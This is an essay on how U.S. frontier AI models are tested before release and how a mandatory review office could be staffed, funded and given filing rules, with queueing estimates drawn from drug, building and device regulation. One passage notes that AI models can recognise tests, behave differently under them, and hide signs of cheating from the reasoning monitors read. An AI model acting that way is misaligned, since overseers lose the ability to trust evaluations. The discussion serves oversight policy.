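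The revision can't be the only cause of that fall. The 2024 cut-off had led many manufacturers to apply sooner, so 2025 would have brought fewer applications anyway, and some companies had cut their product ranges. Manufacturers had also begun putting applications on hold by early 2024, before Parliament's resolution. Team-NB's explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have asked manufacturers how much the proposed changes affected their timing.

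The shortage of reviewers may return when the delayed files arrive. The first extended deadline is in December 2027. Team-NB says a new reviewer takes 12 to 18 months to train, so someone hired in December 2026 would be ready between December 2027 and June 2028.

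## Frontier AI: what is reviewed before release, and who wants a mandatory gate

In the United States, no company needs the government's approval to release an AI model. About five American developers make the most capable models, often called frontier models. They voluntarily let government testers see some of these before release. So there is no backlog to study like the ones that drug makers, English builders and European device makers faced. But in 2026 officials delayed models from two of the developers, and several proposals would make testing compulsory.

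### Who tests models now

The main American tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that works under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the proposals to strengthen it predate the change and use the old name.

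CAISI has little money for the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times that, so the two comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

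The center also lacks a permanent head. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as director. The next director resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many models it tests or how long it spends on each.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of certain models to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For comparison, the FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug in ten months.

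The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for these abilities and decides which models meet it. The federation wants independent research centers, which already work for the Defense Department and take no money from developers, to check those decisions.

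In August the administration finished the details of its hacking tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House gave no immediate details of how it would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). As of November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

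The British institute tests whether models could help users carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. It can't block a release either. Transformer notes that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found them too, because developers choose what to include in these reports.

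Two sets of rules come closer to requiring a safety file. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models commit to sending the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models by the time the model goes on the market. Neither requires developers to wait for a response before release. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

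### The models that officials held up

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a model already in use. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and alerted officials who had played no part in testing the model.

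The other company was Amazon, which took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent doesn't directly oversee AI testing. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the test findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Bessent and the White House chief of staff then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. By late August, the administration had lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing any changes that made the model safe.

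The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again had only a peripheral role. So the government has held up releases even though its own order disclaims any power to license them.

These delays provide little evidence about whether slow review produces poor files, because the quality of the developers' files doesn't seem to have decided either case. They could still affect future files, because a developer has less reason to prepare its test results carefully if it believes an official's phone call counts for more. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received no such order, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War.

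Developers have also hurried when they weren't waiting for a regulator, so slow approval can't be the only cause of haste. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card, which summarizes its safety tests, about three weeks later. Both cases are old by the standards of AI.

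### The argument for a gate

Sexton wants a mandatory review that can stop a release. Sexton argues in the memo that the government checks medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the most powerful AI models could do comparable harm by helping people build biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. Sexton also lists cars, but they are a weaker example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. A voluntary system also lets a developer withdraw at any time.

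The proposal includes measures to limit the damage from a wrong decision. Any block would last for a fixed time, and the government could reverse it. Operators of critical infrastructure would get a model before the public, so they could use it to defend themselves. Congress would give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

One objection to a mandatory gate is that it creates a queue. Sexton concedes that developers release frontier models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. New drugs are a better comparison, but even after user fees had paid for more reviewers, the median standard drug took about 14 months to win approval. That would be too slow for a product that its maker may replace within a year.

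The other objection is that a future administration could use the president's power to block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. The Fable 5 directive makes that easy to imagine. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money and prominence.

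Sexton replies that the government already has a veto, so the choice is whether that veto has rules. I find this only half convincing as an argument for the gate.

A new law would restrain the president only if it also limited the use of export controls, because a gate at CAISI alone would leave the Commerce Department's existing power in place.

Anthropic also supports a gate. Two days before the directive against Fable 5, it proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed the tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology briefly describes the plan while critiquing a rival proposal from OpenAI.

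Some members of Congress would rather use private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, an auditor that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether the model should go out. The developers would also pay the auditors. England abandoned a similar arrangement for high-rises after the Grenfell Tower fire. European device makers still choose and pay their reviewers, who differ in what they demand.

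### Mandatory testing without a veto

OpenAI published its own plan in the same week as the executive order. Under the plan, the most capable models would have to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and would remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

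Khan argues that a rule like this constrains developers least when the tester is busiest, because the model ships if the tester is overloaded. Khan suggests matching the funding to the workload, or giving CAISI a time-limited extension when it runs late. Khan sees some merit in OpenAI's design, which avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its users, but thinks the design fails for the worst risks because neither disclosure nor liability can undo a catastrophe.

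The deadline could also reward poor files by letting developers release models before a full evaluation. Suppose CAISI has 30 days and needs 20 of them for testing. If the developer sends everything on the first day, CAISI finishes with ten days to spare. If CAISI has to wait five days for missing material three times, it needs 35 days, and the developer can release the model before the evaluation is finished. OpenAI's plan excuses developers when CAISI is late because of "other constraints", but leaves unclear whether these include the developer's own slow answers.

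Stopping the clock while the developer answers would remove that reward, but it could hide long delays, as it did in the FDA's review of medical devices.

A small number of applicants doesn't guarantee a short queue either. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and one team tests them in turn. If each test takes two weeks, the team is busy 77% of the time, and the formula used earlier gives an average wait of almost seven weeks. If each test takes one week, the average wait is four or five days. Both waits would be longer if releases bunched together, as rivals' releases might. Under OpenAI's rule, the seven-week queue would never form, because models would leave the queue when their deadlines passed. The overload would appear as unfinished evaluations, so a regulator that reported only waiting times would seem to be doing well.

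| Rule or proposal | Testing before release | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Nobody, under the order |
| OpenAI's plan | Mandatory for the most capable models | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Private audits, with no verdict required before release | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's plan | Government testing modelled on aviation | The government |
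| Sexton's plan | Mandatory | CAISI or licensed private auditors |

### Disclosure and checks after release

The United States currently relies mostly on AI developers to police themselves. The June order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized the order for still allowing companies to release powerful models.

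Disclosure creates no queue, and Khan considers it the easiest part of OpenAI's plan to put into practice, because companies already publish safety frameworks and Congress could copy the reporting formats in SB 53 and the EU code. Checks after release are also more useful for AI than for buildings, because the government could take Fable 5 offline, while a badly designed tower has to be repaired with people living in it. Taking a model offline only works while the developer runs it on its own systems. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't see how people use it.

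The weakness of these reports is that the developer writes them, chooses what to test and decides what to redact as a trade secret or a security risk. An annual audit wouldn't fix this if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. Khan proposes that developers confidentially file an unredacted version with a regulator, who could check it for completeness. No review would follow, and the developer could release the model while the regulator checked the filing.

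Incident reports depend on a definition of an incident, which can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later the government still had not settled which attacks must be reported. OpenAI also wants federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did that before CAISI was ready, developers would be free of SB 53 with no working replacement.

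### Where the comparison with drugs, buildings and devices fails

With 20 files a year, one file changes the first-cycle approval rate by five percentage points, so it would take years to see whether submissions were getting better or worse. Each developer would get several decisions a year, however, and could learn from them quickly if the tester explained its reasons. Developers would learn little from one another while CAISI's reports stay unpublished. A company making its first frontier model would probably do worst, as companies without an approved drug did at FDA.

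A bigger difference is that nobody has settled what a complete file contains. FDA could fault device makers for leaving out a description of the device. For AI, Khan notes that there are no agreed ways to measure the loss of human control over a model, or a model's contribution to building its own successors, and that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", a term much of its plan depends on. Disputes over how much detail to provide would be worse than England's. A tester could check that a document exists, but would find it much harder to refuse a file for weak evidence.

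OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of the missing measurements with the developers. Some collaboration is unavoidable because those companies have much of the expertise. But the arrangement would be like letting drug makers help decide which trial results count as success, and Khan argues that the public body should keep the final say and publish its methods.

A model can also change during the review. A developer can retrain a model or replace its safeguards in days, whereas a generic drug maker can't alter its tablet without new tests that take months. The dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards, and a tester might have examined a different version of them from the one the public used. OpenAI's plan would need a threshold for when a new version requires another evaluation. If the threshold were too low, small updates would fill the queue, and if it were too high, developers could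 make large changes without another evaluation.

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use and can behave differently when they do. Nothing in the other three fields resembles this. Models can also learn to keep signs of cheating out of the reasoning that monitors read. An honest developer could therefore submit a complete file whose reassuring results don't hold in ordinary use. Neither faster review nor a stricter check for missing documents would solve this problem.

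A drug company must go through FDA to sell in the United States, so it will put up with a long wait. Under the present voluntary agreements, an AI developer that finds testing too slow can skip it. A long queue would therefore reduce the number of models tested, and the developers who still submitted theirs might be the ones most confident in them.

### Which poor files to expect

Incomplete files are the most likely problem under any of these arrangements. Developers who don't know how much evidence is enough will often send too little, and those who do know can leave out damaging results when they write and redact the report. European device files stayed incomplete even after reviewers had time to spare, so adding testers alone probably wouldn't solve the problem for AI files either.

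Developers are also likely to rush their files, because they compete to release first. The closest parallel is the race among generic drug makers to file first. A fixed release date would act like a filing deadline. If a developer announces a launch before testing starts, both the testing and the file have to fit into the time left.

Submitting early to hold a place in the queue is probably rare while the government gets at most 30 days for review and developers don't need its approval. A mandatory gate with a long queue would change that. A developer could submit an early version of its model, keep training it while it waited, and ask the tester to accept the final version as an update. Drug companies did much the same before user fees.

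OpenAI's rule would encourage a different kind of gaming, in which a developer submits a file that looks complete but leads to slow rounds of questions until the deadline passes. A single case would be hard to tell from ordinary disorganization, but the tactic would become visible if the same developer's evaluations kept running out of time while its rivals' finished.

Safety submissions will go out of date mostly because developers change their models quickly, and only a little because of the wait for approval. Even a 30-day review could end with a verdict on a version the developer no longer plans to release.

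## Staffing and filing rules for a frontier AI review

A review office that needs three weeks to test a model could still take more than a year to clear it if the office has slightly too few reviewers and sends back too many files. The inputs to the illustrative estimate below are invented because no country has run such a review long enough to provide real ones. Suppose, as before, that five developers together file 20 models a year, and that one team takes an average of three weeks for each review pass.

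### Two teams or three

If reviewers return 40% of passes, the average file needs 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 passes. Twenty files then need about 33 passes, or 100 team-weeks of work a year. Two teams can supply 104 team-weeks, which looks like enough.

The standard formula for several teams sharing one queue gives a different answer. Let *n* be the number of teams, *s* the average length of a pass, *a* the work divided by 52 weeks (here 100/52 = 1.92), and *u* = *a*/*n* the utilisation. Then

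chance that all teams are busy = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

average wait per pass = chance that all teams are busy × *s* / (*n* × (1 − *u*))

where *A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! and *B* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) / (1 − *u*). With three teams, *u* is 0.64, *A* is 4.77 and *B* is 3.30. All three teams are therefore busy 41% of the time, and the average wait is 0.41 × 3 / (3 × 0.36), or about 1.1 weeks. With two teams, both are busy 94% of the time and the wait is about 37 weeks.

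| Return rate | Work a year | Teams | Utilisation | Average wait per pass | Total time with the reviewer, per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 team-weeks | 2 | 96% | 37 weeks | 66 weeks |
| 40% | 100 team-weeks | 3 | 64% | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 67 team-weeks | 2 | 64% | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10% | 67 team-weeks | 3 | 43% | 2 days | 4 weeks |

If better files cut the return rate from 40% to about 17%, two teams would match the total time of three teams at the 40% rate. Shortening the average pass from three weeks to two would reduce the work to 67 team-weeks, as would cutting returns from 40% to 10%. AI agents might help shorten passes, and OpenAI's plan suggests using AI in outside assessments.

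The 37-week wait is a long-run average. If two teams started with no backlog, the wait would be very roughly 7 weeks at the end of the first year and would keep rising for many years. An office could easily conclude from its first annual report that it was only slightly understaffed.

The formula also assumes that files arrive independently, but rival developers may well release together. Suppose five files arrive in the same week and each review takes exactly three weeks. Three idle teams would finish three reviews after three weeks and the other two after six. Two idle teams would finish the last review after nine weeks.

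Either result would overrun the government's present 30-day window, described in Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A model that waits more than nine days has less than three weeks of that window left. Even without bunching, three teams would leave about 26% of passes waiting that long at a 40% return rate, and about 8% at a 10% return rate.

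An office could reduce the bunching by asking developers when they expect to file. England's building regulator already invites applicants to share forward plans. The dates should not reserve a place in the queue, or developers would book slots for models they might never finish.

Another option is to give each developer its own team. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. With the inputs above, the average wait with five separate teams would be almost two weeks, longer than with three shared teams, because one company's team would sit idle while another's had a queue. Evaluators inside a company could make up the time by starting before the file was ready, but they would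 be more likely to adopt the company's point of view.

### Finding and keeping reviewers

Woodcock and Junod write that new FDA reviewers took about two years to become productive, and that drug companies then began hiring away the best ones at double the pay. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that FDA lost an average of 10.5% of its medical officers and 14.1% of its statisticians a year from 1998 to 2000. The National Institutes of Health, another federal agency that competes for scientists, lost 4.7% and 3.7%. FDA gave about 250 reviewers retention payments of up to 10% of salary, far less than the raise drug companies offered.

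Because of turnover, a review office needs more staff than its number of teams suggests. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and replacements contribute nothing for two years, a fifth of the staff are always in training. Three working teams of eight then need 30 employees instead of 24. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, they need 40. These figures are a little high, since new reviewers do some useful work in their first two years. But AI companies pay very well, so turnover could be worse than FDA's.

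Reviewers who are short of time also cut back on training. FDA wanted its reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training, mentoring and professional development. GAO found that those reviewing biological products averaged 12, and FDA officials said staff were skipping training to meet deadlines. Losing that time would matter much more in frontier AI review, where the tests change every few months.

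Salaries are a smaller obstacle than they look. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, 30 reviewers would cost $15 million. That is about the whole 2026 budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, but only 15% of the $100 million a year that several proposals would give it. Khan thinks that at that level experts and classified computing facilities would cost more than the computing itself, because running a model for tests is cheap compared with training one.

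OpenAI's plan would let CAISI hire quickly under rules like those of the federal program for subsidizing chip factories, and bring in industry researchers for temporary tours. Khan notes that faster hiring doesn't close the pay gap. Since the necessary expertise barely exists outside the AI companies, some movement of staff between them and the office is almost unavoidable, and Khan wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. But a researcher who can't return to a developer for two years has less reason to leave it, so a short cooling-off period combined with a strict ban on reviewing a former employer may work better than a long one.

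Regulators usually respond to a shortage of reviewers by bringing in outside specialists, with mixed results. The 2002 renewal of the drug review fees let FDA use independent consultants in reviews of biotechnology products, but FDA never did, and the provision lapsed. England used outside specialists to review high-rises, but assembling them took weeks.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they are due to hire private auditors whether or not a review office uses them. Khan argues that certified private assessors make sense when the government has too many cases to handle, which is hardly true with about five developers. Where companies do hire auditors, Khan suggests rotating them and having someone other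 than the company select them.

Outside specialists are probably most useful during surges, such as when five models arrive together. The office could sign contracts with them in advance, choose who works on which model and pay them itself. That would avoid spending weeks assembling a team.

### Fees or public money

User fees paid for 7% of FDA's drug review in 1993 and nearly half by 2001. Companies had agreed to the fees largely because approval even one month sooner was worth more than the fee. AI developers compete to release first, so they might accept fees for the same reason.

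The main objection to fees is that reviewers will favor whoever pays them. FDA staff raised it in 1983, when they rejected fees, and Senator Ted Kennedy long opposed fees for the same reason. FDA answered that fees bought a decision by a certain date, and that the decision could be a rejection. At a 2007 workshop, a former commissioner asked other former commissioners whether they would choose fees or the same amount of public money. They all chose public money, including David Kessler, who had led the negotiations for the fees.

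The safety record is inconclusive. GAO found that 6 of the 193 wholly new drugs (3.1%) that FDA approved in the eight years before the fees later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 9 of the 259 (3.5%) approved in the eight years after. Within the later period, the rate rose from 1.6% to 5.3% as FDA's deadlines became shorter. That was an increase from two drugs to seven, and FDA objected that the numbers were too small to show anything. Some of the withdrawals also happened because doctors and patients had misused the drugs.

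Fees more clearly harmed FDA's other work. To keep collecting them, the agency had to maintain its own spending on drug review, and it usually spent more than it had to, to be safe. It also had to cover pay rises that Congress hadn't funded. By 2001, FDA had about 1,000 more posts in drug review than in 1992 and about 1,000 fewer in the rest of the agency, including food safety and medical devices. CAISI also develops standards and methods, and that work would be the obvious thing to cut if fees came with review deadlines.

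Industry influence is a greater danger in AI than in medicine because only about five companies would pay fees. If fees funded the whole office, each developer would supply about a fifth of the budget, and under a voluntary system it could withdraw that money by no longer filing. FDA renegotiates its targets with industry every five years, and five companies could dominate such a negotiation. Per-file fees are also an unstable source of revenue. FDA's budget plans in the late 1990s assumed that the number of fee-paying applications would grow by 7% a year, and collections fell well short.

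Congress or a hostile administration can cut public funding. A sensible mix would pay permanent staff from multi-year appropriations and cover surges in workload with a flat annual levy on developers above a certain size. If the law fixed the levy and the Treasury collected it, the office would gain nothing from approving a model or persuading a company to file one.

### What a complete file contains

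*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how the White House previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Developers need to know what a complete file contains before they can submit one.

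An office could publish a list of required documents, a list of required tests, or a required form of argument. A document list is easy to check and easy to satisfy with empty documents. A test list is more demanding, but developers would train models to do well on the listed tests, and the list would soon be out of date.

The third option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards stop it from sharing the knowledge. Each reason needs its own evidence. A missing test leaves a claim without evidence, so a reviewer can find the gap quickly.

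England's advice on high-rises is similar. The Building Safety Regulator's *Getting building control applications right* tells applicants to identify what has to comply, explain which standards they used and why, and justify the design with evidence. Its test for sufficient detail is whether a professional who doesn't know the project can follow the reasoning. In a selection of files that the regulator rejected after the completeness check, 89% of those for existing buildings and 73% of those for new ones had too little detail. These figures reflect reviewers' judgments, so they can't show whether applicants were careless or were guessing how much detail was needed. Either way, "sufficient detail" is clearly the phrase that needs defining.

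A developer can game a safety case in a way it can't game a list of forms, because it chooses the argument and can leave out the risk it handles worst. It can also use AI to produce hundreds of fluent pages with almost no effort. The office should therefore name the risks that every case must address, limit the length, and require a reference to the raw results for each claim. It can publish the kinds of evidence it wants while keeping the test questions secret. Where the threshold is classified, as with hacking, it can still publish the format.

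### A quick check at the door

A completeness check can provide much of the benefit of the third team. If half of the returns in the illustration are for missing material, and the office catches those files before review, reviewers would return 25% of the files that reach them. The work would drop from 100 team-weeks to 80, and the average wait with two teams would drop from 37 weeks to about 4. If each check takes one person two days, the checks would take about 67 working days a year.

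The completeness check has to be fast because an AI developer can run many missing tests in a week, while a drug company may need months to run a missing study. If the check took two weeks, a developer could file early and finish the work while the office was checking. An AI office should aim to check a file in about two days and should judge it as it stood on arrival. A developer that failed would lose its place in the queue. A longer queue increases both this penalty and the temptation to file early to hold a place.

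If a refusal restarts the review clock, a busy office can meet its deadlines by refusing files for trivial reasons. It is also likely to refuse some files by mistake, as generic drug makers found. The office should refuse a file only for something on the published list, and let a developer that disagrees insist on a review, as the FDA does for new drugs. If the developer then fails the review for the same reason, the refusal was right.

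### Advice before filing

GAO found that a typical meeting between FDA and a company during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers, and that a comprehensive one took 125 to 545 hours of staff time, most of it in preparation. An AI review team of eight people working for three weeks supplies 960 hours, so a comprehensive meeting would take 13% to 57% as much staff time as one review pass. If reviewers initially return 40% of files of a given type, a 125-hour meeting must lower that rate to 35% to save as much staff time as it uses, and a 545-hour meeting must lower it to 9%.

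The evidence that meetings help is mixed. For new drugs, companies that met with FDA did no better overall than those that didn't. England's regulator describes an applicant who planned to submit more than 80 projects. Reviewers found the first few unclear and held one feedback session, after which the applicant could revise the whole set. The regulator gives no approval figures for those projects, but one meeting is little work if it improves more than 80 submissions.

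AI developers are also repeat applicants, though on a smaller scale. One long meeting a year with each developer, plus short calls about individual models, would take much less time than 20 full meetings.

Developers could use meetings to find out how the office tests models, or to collect casual remarks and later present them as promises. Written minutes help prevent the latter, and the FDA agreed in 1997 to produce them within 30 days of each meeting. The office could also publish its general answers without naming the model, so that first-time applicants learn what the others already know. People who give advice find it harder to reject a file that follows it. England avoided this at first by refusing to advise, which left applicants guessing. Having someone who didn't attend the meeting sign the final decision would offer protection with fewer drawbacks.

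### Parts sent as they are ready

A developer's security arrangements, incident-handling procedure and rules for deciding on a release stay the same from one model to the next. If reviewing these parts of the file takes one of the three weeks, and reviewers do it once a year for each developer instead of once for each model, the work falls from 100 team-weeks to 75. Two teams could then manage with an average wait of about two weeks.

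Accepting unfinished drug applications let some FDA reviews drag on for years. To prevent similar delays with test results, the review clock for a model starts only when the last part of the submission arrives, and each part must be finished when the developer sends it.

A developer might still send early drafts to get reviewers' comments. To discourage this, the office could treat each part as final once it arrives and put any replacement at the back of the queue. It should also ask developers to confirm in a signed statement with each model that the annual parts are still accurate, because a company could change its security arrangements the month after reviewers approved them.

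### Changes during the review

The review has to cover the model the public will use. A developer can register a short code calculated from the model's weights, which would change if anyone altered the weights. Reviewers could check that the code is the same at the start of the review, at the end and on release. The code doesn't cover safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the developer would have to register those separately.

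The rules could let developers make the fixes that reviewers ask for and tighten safeguards without losing their place in the queue. Any other change would send the file back to the end. A total freeze on changes would be the simplest rule, but it would stop a developer from fixing a flaw that reviewers had just found. With no limits, a developer could file an early version and keep training. Developers would be tempted to pass off a retraining as a requested fix, so reviewers should rerun a sample of all the tests on the new version, including tests unrelated to the fix.

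This rule works only if the queue is short. A developer can leave a model unchanged for four weeks, but after 37 weeks it would have a better one and would want to submit that one instead. If the wait got that long, the office would have to choose between reviewing obsolete models and allowing developers to replace them.

### When an altered model needs a new review

Deciding which updates count as new models could matter more than hiring. If developers updated each of the 20 models five times a year and every update needed a full review, the office would have 600 team-weeks of work and need at least 12 teams. If one update in ten needed a review, the workload would be 150 team-weeks, but the average wait with three teams would still rise from one week to about 24.

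A threshold for review could depend on how much extra training the model has had, how much its scores on a standard set of tests have improved, or whether the developer has loosened a safeguard. The amount of training is easy to verify but a poor guide to danger. Test scores are a better guide, although a model that recognizes the tests could hide an improvement. Loosening a safeguard should probably always trigger a short review of that safeguard alone.

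A developer could avoid any threshold by splitting one large change into several small ones. Applicants in England have done something that looks similar, though their motive is unknown. In the regulator's analysis, 43% of the rejected files for existing buildings covered only a small part of the planned work. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version they examined, instead of the last version the developer released. The office could also test the public version at random times, which would take little staff time and catch undeclared changes.

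Some proposals would increase the number of filings. The SAFE AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and Khan expects versions and internal uses to multiply. An office that reviewed internal models would need to set a much higher threshold for updates at first, or hire staff before the law took effect.

### When the clock runs out

A deadline needs a rule for what happens when the office misses it. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model. Under the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, a developer would need approval before release, so a late decision would keep the model off the market. Holding the model is safer if the danger is real. But it would also let an official block a model for political reasons by not making a decision, and the office would face no penalty for a permanent backlog.

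Khan's alternative, a time-limited extension, temporarily avoids both defaults. With three teams and a 40% return rate, fifteen more days would cut the share of passes that overrun from 26% to about 12%. But if extensions become routine, the real deadline becomes 45 days. The office should be able to extend once, with a published reason. After that, a named official should have to decide whether to approve the release, limit it or block it for a fixed period, and explain the decision in writing.

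Limited release lets defenders of critical systems use a model while testing continues. The government tried a version of this in June 2026, when OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as McNeal (2026) reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Approving customers one at a time replaces a queue of models with a longer queue of customers. A published list of eligible groups, such as hospitals and power companies, would limit access in the same way without a new decision for each customer.

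The office also has to decide whether the time a developer spends answering its questions counts toward the review deadline. It is better to exclude that time but publish the total review time, along with the number of days the office and the developer each took, so that long delays are visible.

### The cost of a refused file

A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would hardly notice if the regulator kept a quarter of its fee, as FDA does. The largest developers would care much more about losing their place in the queue, because that would cause them to lose two or three weeks to a rival.

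Under a voluntary system the penalty can't be heavy, because a developer that expects to lose weeks can skip the review. A mandatory system could bill developers for the reviewers' hours from the second pass onwards. Small developers should perhaps face no penalty for their first refusal, since they have had no chance to learn.

The objection to charging drug companies for repeat reviews was that the FDA often asked for new data. AI developers therefore shouldn't pay for a repeat review that reviewers caused by asking for something outside the published requirements. Any fees should also go to the Treasury, because an office that kept them would earn more by returning more submissions.

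### No reward for filing first

Fixed dates and prizes produced rushes in all the fields where companies could gain from them, even when the queue itself gave no reason to hurry. AI companies already have a large incentive to be first, because it wins them customers. No filing rule can remove that incentive, but the office can avoid adding another.

The most likely mistake is in the law's start date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. At 20 models a year, developers would release about 30 models in that time. If models already on the market were exempt, every developer with a nearly finished model would have a reason to release it before the start date. A law could avoid this by covering any model still available after that date, and by assigning developers different filing months so that the files didn't all arrive at once.

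Reviewing files in order of arrival, with no other advantage for filing first, is probably better than announcing all decisions on models filed in the same month on the same day. Same-day announcements would remove the benefit of filing a week earlier, but developers would then file at the end of each month, causing the bunching that the office most needs to avoid.

Government purchasing could create a similar race. If agencies bought from whichever company cleared the review first, developers would rush their files to win the contract. Agencies could instead set a closing date and consider every model that had passed by then.

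### Counting every file

Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year. The office refuses 5 before review, developers withdraw 3, and reviewers approve 9 of the remaining 12 on the first pass. The approval rate is 75% if the office counts only the 12 reviewed decisions, and 45% if it counts all 20 submissions. England's regulator switched from counting all submissions to counting only decisions, and its published rate jumped.

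With so few files, the office should publish counts instead of rates, covering files received, refused, withdrawn, returned, approved, limited and released without a finished review. It should follow each model from first submission to release, because counts of submissions can look better when staff persuade a developer to withdraw a weak file and resubmit it as a new one. The most useful single figure for a developer is the total time from first submission to decision.

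Developers would object that the counts reveal unreleased models to competitors, and with five companies that objection would be reasonable. The office could wait to publish the counts until a model was public, or for six months if the developer never released it. It should publish the reasons for refusals along with the counts, so that outsiders can tell whether the files have improved or the check has become less strict.

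### How the advice depends on the cause

The right place to start depends on why files are poor.

| Measure | If delay causes poor files | If poor files cause delay | If unclear standards cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third team | The main remedy | Useful, though better files could replace it | Shortens the wait but leaves the faults |
| Published definition of a complete file | A modest help | Needed before refusing files fairly | The main remedy |
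| Fast check, with loss of place | Stops place-holding | The main remedy | Unfair without the definition |
| Advice before filing | Helps if lack of advice is the problem | Little help with careless applicants | Very useful |
| Limits on changes during review | Stops developers from finishing models in the queue | Saves repeated testing | Little effect |
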